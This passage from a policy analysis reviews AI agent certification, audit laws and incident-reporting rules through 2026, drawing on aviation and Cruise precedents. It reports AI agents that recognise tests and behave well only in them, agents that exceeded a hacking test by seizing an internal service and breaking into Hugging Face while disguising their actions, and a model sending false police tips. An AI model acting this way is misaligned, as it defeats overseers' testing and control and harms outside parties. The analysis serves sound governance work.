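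Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a fuel-efficient new Airbus. The MAX had bigger engines than older 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose back down.

The first version of MCAS was fairly harmless. It acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when two kinds of measurement both triggered it, and could move the tail at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds. The new version could move the tail 2.5 degrees and needed only one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS didn't compare them. If the pilot corrected the plane and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could act again five seconds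 later.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some of a manufacturer's employees check on its behalf whether aircraft meet safety rules. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this programme, overseen by an FAA office with a few dozen staff. The FAA handed Boeing much of the review of MCAS, the automated flight-control software on the 737 MAX. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

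The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know how powerful MCAS had become, and they agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed time in a simulator. Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA knew about this and didn't report it.

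On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. The plane's MCAS software kept pushing the nose down, and the captain pulled it back up more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to switch the system off. That December, the FAA estimated that without a repair, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after most other countries had.

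Inspectors had approved a product based on what Boeing told them about an earlier, weaker version. More government testing might have helped, but so would a rule requiring Boeing to report the change to everyone who had relied on the old description.

American airlines could fly the MAX again from November 2020. The new software compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and can't overpower the pilot. Pilots now have to train in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to give the FAA more information about safety-critical systems, and the FAA has to check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on new systems of this kind. The FAA must also approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf.

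These reforms address what went wrong with MCAS but did less about manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-flight. Investigators found that the plane had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place, so it didn't match its certified design.

### What could an inspector certify in an AI agent?

Unlike an airliner, which has a fixed design and a known purpose, a general-purpose agent may get a new model every few months, and its user may ask it to do anything from booking a flight to rewriting a database.

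Frequent updates soon make the evidence obsolete. Suppose a pharmacy wants to show that its agent makes a lethal dosing error less than once in a million orders. By the 3/n rule, it needs three million orders without such an error, which takes 60 days if its branches handle 50,000 orders a day. A developer that replaces the model every two months would withdraw each version at about the time the pharmacy had collected enough evidence on it.

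A harder problem arises if the agent can recognise tests, because the 3/n rule assumes that tests resemble real use. Suppose the agent recognises a share r of its n tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other n(1 − r) tests then provide evidence, so the bound becomes 3/[n(1 − r)], which nobody can calculate without knowing r. If the agent recognises 90% of three million tests, the pharmacy has ruled out only error rates above 1 in 100,000, not those above 1 in a million as it thinks. If the agent recognises all of them, the tests give no bound, however many there are.

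A system can pass certification by behaving differently during the test. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and clean their exhaust properly only during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars in ordinary driving. An AI agent might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, but the remedy is similar. In Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution argues that continuous evidence, including monitoring and incident reports after release, should replace one-time certification. She also thinks agents are harder to test than chatbots because their surroundings change in response to what they do. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University adds that an agent may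 take thousands of steps over 20 or 30 hours.

The limits around an agent are much easier to certify than the agent itself. An engineer can fit the water plant with a pump too small to deliver a lethal dose of chlorine, and an inspector can check its output with a measuring jug. The pump's certificate stays valid whichever model the company installs, even one that recognises when it is being tested. At PocketOS, an inspector who knew nothing about how the model worked could have checked whether the agent's account could delete the backups.

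This works best for a dangerous job with a clear limit, though the inspector also has to check for ways around that limit. It is harder for an agent that writes software, because nothing comparable to pump size marks a line of code as harmful. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, suggests that companies decide how closely to monitor an agent by looking at the stakes, whether its actions are reversible, and what it has access to. The same three factors would be sensible criteria for deciding which uses need a certificate.

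An inspector could also certify how well the developer handles failures. She might start a harmless agent that breaks a rule on purpose, then time how long the staff take to notice and stop it. OpenAI's staff responded to several warnings in the summer of 2026 but resumed testing before they understood the problem. A drill might have revealed that weakness without anyone having to predict what the agents would do. The drill would be weak evidence if the staff knew the date in advance, just as a test is weak evidence about an agent that recognises it.

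### Self-assessment in Europe

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a certificate for an AI system before release. The maker of a "high-risk" system must carry out a conformity assessment, checking the system, its documents and the maker's quality controls against the Act's requirements. The high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, so it could well cover the chlorine agent.

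For most of the list, including water, the maker assesses its own system. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and products like medical devices that already needed outside approval. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the maker planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This is practical for systems that are updated often, though a maker could avoid reassessment by describing its planned changes very broadly.

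These duties haven't started. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems on the high-risk list and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. General-purpose models have separate rules and don't need a conformity assessment. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, but that power applies once the model is on the market.

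### Audits and reviews in America

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary review in which developers may give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, as MeriTalk reports. Outsiders have found the arrangement hard to judge, and in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework for these reviews.

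Under the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29, each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies are therefore in much the same position as the factories in Gujarat before the experiment.

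#### Three state laws

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026. SB 813 lets a state agency recognise "independent verification organizations". An analysis for the California State Assembly calls them "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system does better than the legal minimum. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria. A company may pay the verifier that assesses it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

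SB 813 can't block unsafe systems, because it doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A company might still want an audit, because a court may treat one that follows a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The pharmacy chain could show the jury its audit, but the mother could still argue that the auditor had missed the fault.

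The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering with the state, and registered auditors must meet standards of independence. Legislators weakened one of these standards. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final version bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. Auditors who hope to work for the company later therefore still have a reason to be lenient.

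Illinois went further with SB 315, the first American law to require large developers of frontier models to have an outside audit every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on July 6, 2026. Some duties begin on January 1, 2027, but the requirements for audits and written safety frameworks begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

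The auditor in Illinois checks whether a developer has complied with the law, which largely means following the developer's own framework. A developer with a lenient framework could pass easily. The audit is also annual, so a company could release several models between audits. Developers must publish a report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, but this requirement doesn't make them get permission first.

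#### Two federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the federal government block a release. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes two levels of outside checking. Developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those that spend at least $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would also need a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time, to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

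A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. Renewing the 90-day order would require a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. Because the power covers internal use, it could in principle apply to agents like those that attacked Hugging Face during a test. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns after certain incidents.

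The FRONTIER Act uses a questionable standard for precautions, accepting them if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $10 billion and expected catastrophic harm of $4 billion, and a $100 million safeguard would halve that harm. The model would pass without the safeguard, even though the safeguard would prevent expected harm worth 20 times its cost. A better test would be whether the developer has taken every precaution worth its cost, which is roughly the test in negligence law.

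Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a verifier would lose its licence if models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to be strict with the companies that pay them. It could also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the important ones harder to find.

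The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, comes closest to a licence. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying it after a substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days to review the model and could take 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined. Without a deadline, though, the agency could delay models indefinitely. Even with one, a company that made a substantial modification every two months might have a model under review almost all the time.

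Neither bill would do much about ordinary accidents. The NSA would check whether systems could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as California's SB 53, so the risk of an agent poisoning 60 people by mistake might not count. Some objections to restricting releases also apply to both bills, but they are weaker against a short review of a company's own agents.

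| Measure | Who checks | Status in December 2026 | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The government | Passed; full scheme planned for late 2027 | Yes, but only for vehicles |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the maker | Duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, though most makers will assess themselves |
| June 2 executive order | The government, if the developer agrees | In effect | No |
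| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Signed; voluntary | No |
| California SB 813 | A recognised verifier, if the company wants one | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors | Signed; registration compulsory from January 2029 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | An outside auditor, every year | Signed; audits from January 2028 | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors, licensed verifiers and the Secretary of Commerce | Bill | Yes, by emergency order |
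| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Bill | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline |

The FRONTIER Act could also remove some existing protection. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On November 19 she published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules, but no bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The new version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, but Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

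Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has said that AI companies should police themselves.

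## Can incident reporting prevent the next, larger accident?

Inspectors can check only for known dangers, and they often learn of a danger from an accident. Incident reporting is meant to reveal dangers earlier, through failures that did little harm.

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

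### Six steps from a near miss to a repair

Suppose a pharmacy's AI agent doubles a patient's dose, and the patient notices that the tablets look wrong before taking any. This near miss could protect other patients, but only if six steps succeed.

1. Somebody detects the fault. The patient complains, and the staff suspect the agent and not a packing mistake. This can be very slow. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police.
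2. The pharmacy preserves the records. An AI system may respond differently the second time, so investigators can't count on reproducing the error, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which summarises a government workshop held in May 2026. If the pharmacy has deleted the log, they may have nothing to examine.
3. The pharmacy reports the error. The manager may not realise that a near miss counts, or may fear a lawsuit.
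4. An investigator finds the cause. OpenAI's staff looked into several alerts in June and July 2026 and still misjudged what their agents were doing.
5. Somebody tells every other company that uses the agent. Nobody did the equivalent for TWA.
6. The companies correct the fault and look for it elsewhere. After its $7.5 million mistake in 2011, Knight Capital repaired one trading system but didn't check the others.

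If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the rest, all six would work only 26% of the time. A law that guaranteed a report and changed nothing else would raise that to 33%.

Sharing incident reports can help investigators find a rare fault before it seriously injures someone, because the early cases are often scattered across companies. Suppose a doubled dose seriously injures one patient in 50, and investigators need ten cases to recognise the pattern. If twenty pharmacy chains pool their cases, there is an 18% chance that the first ten include a serious injury. If each chain relies on its own cases, and the cases are evenly spread, there will be 180 before any chain has ten, and a 97% chance that they include a serious injury.

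Pooling incident reports doesn't help against a fault that causes no minor incidents first. The mismatch in CrowdStrike's software caused no crashes for five months, then crashed millions of computers in a day.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has received roughly two million reports.

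Suppose a pilot drifts 500 feet below the altitude a controller assigned her. She sends NASA a report, and an analyst may phone her with questions. NASA then removes her name from the report and returns the slip that identifies her, which she keeps as proof that she reported. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and adds many of the anonymous reports to a public database.

The FAA may still learn about her mistake from radar. It can then record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

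- She sent the report within ten days.
- Her mistake was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found her in violation of its rules in the past five years.

NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the reporter's name attached, so the scheme doesn't protect a pilot who flies drunk, and investigators can still pursue anyone whose mistake destroyed a plane. For a small mistake, the FAA gives up a penalty it might never have had the chance to impose and gets an honest account of how the mistake happened.

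AI regulators would find it hard to copy the anonymity NASA gives pilots who report incidents. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. A report that 700 agents had attacked a company that hosts AI models would identify the developer even if its name were removed.

An AI engineer who reports a danger also has more to fear from her employer than from a licensing agency. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law known as SB 53, bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates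 to anyone who uses it.

SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A billing engineer who sees an alarming log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November 2026 that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had been in committee in Congress since May 2025 without a markup, the session in which members amend a bill.

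### What Cruise left out

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, ordered companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. The order applies if the system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash. Since an amendment took effect in June 2025, they have had five days if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. They report minor crashes of driverless cars monthly, and only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car was towed.

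A five-day deadline should make the first reports more accurate, but dropping minor crashes from the reports removes some early warnings. The reports don't include miles driven, so they can't be used to compare companies' crash rates. A company whose cars transmit crash data automatically will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, so its record will look worse.

The order also relies on companies to report incidents fully. In October 2023, after a Cruise car in San Francisco had dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet, Cruise employees held video calls with federal and state officials. They planned to let the footage show the dragging, so nobody mentioned it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the calls. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging at the time, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to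 investigate. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full footage, and suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video from the start. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the employees hadn't intended to deceive anyone, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. But in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

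| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million, and closer reporting for at least two years |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000, with prosecution deferred |

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. Its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors, which owned Cruise, had spent more than $10 billion on the company when it stopped funding the driverless taxis in December 2024.

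The fines came to about $2.1 million, which is too little to make a company report honestly. Suppose an honest report would cost a company $100 million in delays. If the only penalty for hiding the facts is a $2 million fine, the company saves money by hiding them, even if officials are sure to find out. If it could also lose a permit worth $1 billion, honest reporting costs less on average once the chance of discovery is above about 10%. California could threaten to revoke Cruise's permit, but an AI developer usually has no permit that regulators could revoke.

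### Does reporting reduce accidents?

Reports have led to specific repairs. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after learning, partly from companies' crash reports, that Waymo's driverless cars had hit gates, chains and other stationary objects. Waymo changed its software, and in May 2025 it formally recalled 1,212 cars. It fixed the fault before it injured anyone, though it might have done so without an investigation.

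It is harder to show that reporting lowers the number of serious accidents. Fatal crashes of American airliners became much rarer in the decades after 1976, but airlines also gained better simulators, better engines and alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the reports.

Hospitals have tried incident reporting too. *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?*, a 2015 research review by Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, found that the systems could improve how hospitals worked, but found little evidence that fewer patients came to harm. One possible reason is that staff can file reports much faster than anyone can investigate them.

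The number of reports is also a misleading measure of success. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, compared medication errors in several hospital units and found that better-led units recorded more of them, apparently because nurses there felt safer admitting mistakes. If an AI reporting law works, reported incidents should rise at first. A better test would introduce reporting in some places before others and compare deaths or financial losses, which people would notice with or without the law.

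The evidence therefore supports reporting as a way to find faults. Whether it prevents catastrophes depends on what people do with the reports.

### The AI rules in December 2026

No general federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet done concrete harm, as CNA explained in September 2026. Existing laws do require disclosure in some cases. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident they consider material to investors within four business days, and every state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leak.

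The laws and bill in the table are specific to AI. Model weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for an imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
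| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
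| EU AI Act, Article 73, little practical effect yet | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities | Set by each member state |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill | Resisting shutdown, hiding from monitors or other loss of control; or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day |

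Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies under it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice makes its deadline more precise, with a first report due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Article 73 applies to systems classed as high-risk, but the amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, so it probably binds hardly anyone yet.

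California's SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents too, but it sets a penalty only for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest of those companies.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, has lower thresholds for harm than California's and covers some dangerous behaviour that harms nobody. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a covered incident. The company could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in committee.

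Moran had proposed a simpler bill in June. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports to the Commerce Department within seven days, and Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would decide which models to cover and set the thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. It could therefore update the rule easily, but nobody can tell in advance how many incidents the rule would cover.

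### Control incidents and the White House demand

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued voluntary federal guidance for organisations that train and test advanced agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits on the task or its measures for keeping humans in charge. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

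This definition doesn't require harm. If a company tells an agent to practise on a copy of a water plant's controls, but the agent changes the real plant's settings, that is probably a control incident even if an engineer reverses the change before anyone drinks the water. Hoefer points out that an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer.

"Uninstructed" excludes actions that the operator or an attacker told the agent to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance treats an agent as instructed even when it follows a malicious instruction that an outsider hid in a web page. This helps researchers distinguish attacks on an agent from cases where it departs from its instructions on its own, but the water plant's customers would want a report in both cases.

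The guidance recommends ten practices. Several of them address mistakes that OpenAI made before the Hugging Face break-in:

- Keep time-stamped logs that the agents can't alter.
- After an incident, check whether similar agents were involved or whether similar controls failed.
- Before restarting, confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- Notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including those that weren't the final target.
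- Share incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA.

Organisations can ignore this guidance without penalty, although its practices will probably become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, according to National Law Review. The guidance also contains little advice for victims. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach there. He argues that organisations should keep their own records of what outside agents do on their systems. The advice could benefit his company, but it is sound, because Hugging Face detected its attackers before OpenAI knew whose they were.

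On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force said that notifying others and repairing the harm were a national security duty and not optional. But its statement specified no penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, and no way of monitoring compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The task force later asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory rules, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due around February 1, 2027.

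An immediate-disclosure rule applies only once somebody has detected the incident. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip 81 days after Anthropic's model sent it. A reporting deadline would have covered only the last nine of those days, after Anthropic had found the tip, so Anthropic would have met a 15-day limit.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the break-in?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were taking part in a test, and one of the models was an unreleased prototype. Both facts affect how some of these rules apply.

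SB 53 covers models that a developer uses internally, so the prototype's unreleased status wouldn't have exempted it. But nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so the only remaining reporting trigger is a model deceiving its developer. Some agents disguised their actions, and SB 53's exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply because the test was for hacking. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute for years. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't cover the break-in, and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake.

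New York's law wasn't in force, and its similar definitions would have raised the same dispute. The SEC's four-day rule applies to public companies, and OpenAI was private.

Of these rules, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is the most likely to have required a report, though OpenAI could have argued either way. The EU's code of practice treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable, and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers. But the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, which may exempt the prototype. Copied code and credentials also may not count as serious harm to property.

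The AI Kill Switch Act, had it been law, might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers systems that a company offers to others. The sponsors cited the break-in when they introduced the bill, but their draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). The red-teaming exclusion might not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the break-in reached Hugging Face's live servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". It also lets CISA revise which companies and systems are covered without giving the agency the same power over the definition of an incident.

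The federal guidance fits the break-in best. OpenAI had told the agents to hack the test programs, not Hugging Face, so the break-in was a control incident. But the guidance is voluntary and came out three months later.

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in within a day of identifying its agents, so a duty to report the break-in would have changed little. A duty to report control incidents would have mattered earlier, because on July 5 OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by July 8, three days before the main intrusion began, while a 15-day deadline would have allowed OpenAI to wait until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

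OpenAI now wants California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not the visa applications, the police tip or an agent that poisoned a water supply.

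### Accidents between several agents

Reporting rules are usually designed for accidents in which one system went wrong. Suppose different companies made the two waterworks agents, the one that took the chlorine sensor offline and the one that responded by adding chlorine. Each developer could examine its own logs, honestly conclude that its agent had worked as designed, and file no report.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming a single system and a single occurrence. They want the guidelines to cover harm that builds up across several events. Their example is a state-linked group that split a cyberattack into tasks that each looked harmless and gave them to Anthropic's Claude. No single task would clearly have been a reportable incident.

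They also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to be able to report incidents, because outsiders may see an interaction that neither developer can. California's law allows the public to report critical safety incidents, but it requires the Office of Emergency Services to review only the reports that developers send.

The October guidance is better in one respect because its definition covers "one or more" agents. It easily covers the 1,200 agents at OpenAI because they had one operator. It works less well if one company's agent persuades another company's agent to break a rule. The second agent might count as instructed by an adversary, in which case its operator would have no control incident to report.

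When two planes nearly collide, the crews and the controller can each send NASA a report, and analysts can match the reports by time and place. Analysts could match AI companies' reports in the same way if each one gave the exact time, the systems affected and the other agents involved. The waterworks should report too, since it is the only party that saw the chlorine level rise.

### Candid reports and lawsuits

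A useful report describes what failed, when the company found out, and which warnings its engineers had missed. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A more honest report may therefore expose the company to greater legal liability.

Suppose 30 companies use similar agents, and one of them has a near miss. A candid report would help each of the other 29 avoid the same fault and save $200,000, for a total of $5.8 million. If filing the report would also bring the company $2 million in expected legal costs, it will prefer not to file, even though the group would be $3.8 million better off if it did.

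GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early and candid reports, according to Hoefer. A company can hardly hide an accident that put 60 people in hospital, but it can easily hide a near miss, so a duty to report near misses will produce few reports unless companies also have a reason to be honest.

Keeping incident reports from the public only partly protects the companies that file them. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt them from federal and state disclosure laws. Such exemptions let the government refuse a journalist's request for a report, but they don't by themselves stop a court from ordering the company to give its own copy to someone suing it.

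American accident law offers a stronger model. Nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but the underlying facts remain available. The same approach could work for the mother whose pharmacy sent her tablets at double the dose. She would lose a convenient summary, because she couldn't show the jury the developer's report on how to prevent the next error, but she could still obtain the agent's logs and question the staff.

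Such protection needs limits like those in aviation. It shouldn't cover false reports, or prosecutors would have had no case against Cruise. It also shouldn't cover logs, because a company could then hide damaging facts by attaching the logs to a report. And it should require early reporting, since a company that reports only after a victim sues gives the public very little in exchange for the protection.

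Without a rule of this kind, lawyers will protect their clients in other ways. National Law Review notes that the October guidance does not address privilege, which lets a client keep legal advice secret. The publication suggests that companies preserve privilege by running some investigations under a lawyer's direction. That is reasonable advice for a company that expects a lawsuit, but it gives the company a reason not to share what it learns.

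### Reports that nobody can act on

Suppose OpenAI had sent California a report on July 8. The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires, would have had to judge what the agents' takeover of an internal service meant, after OpenAI's own experts had just misjudged it. Even if the office had understood the danger, it would have had no power under SB 53 to stop a test. It could have passed the report to the governor, the legislature, federal officials or other state agencies. From January 2027 the office must also publish an annual summary without companies' names, but may have to leave out the most useful details to protect trade secrets and security.

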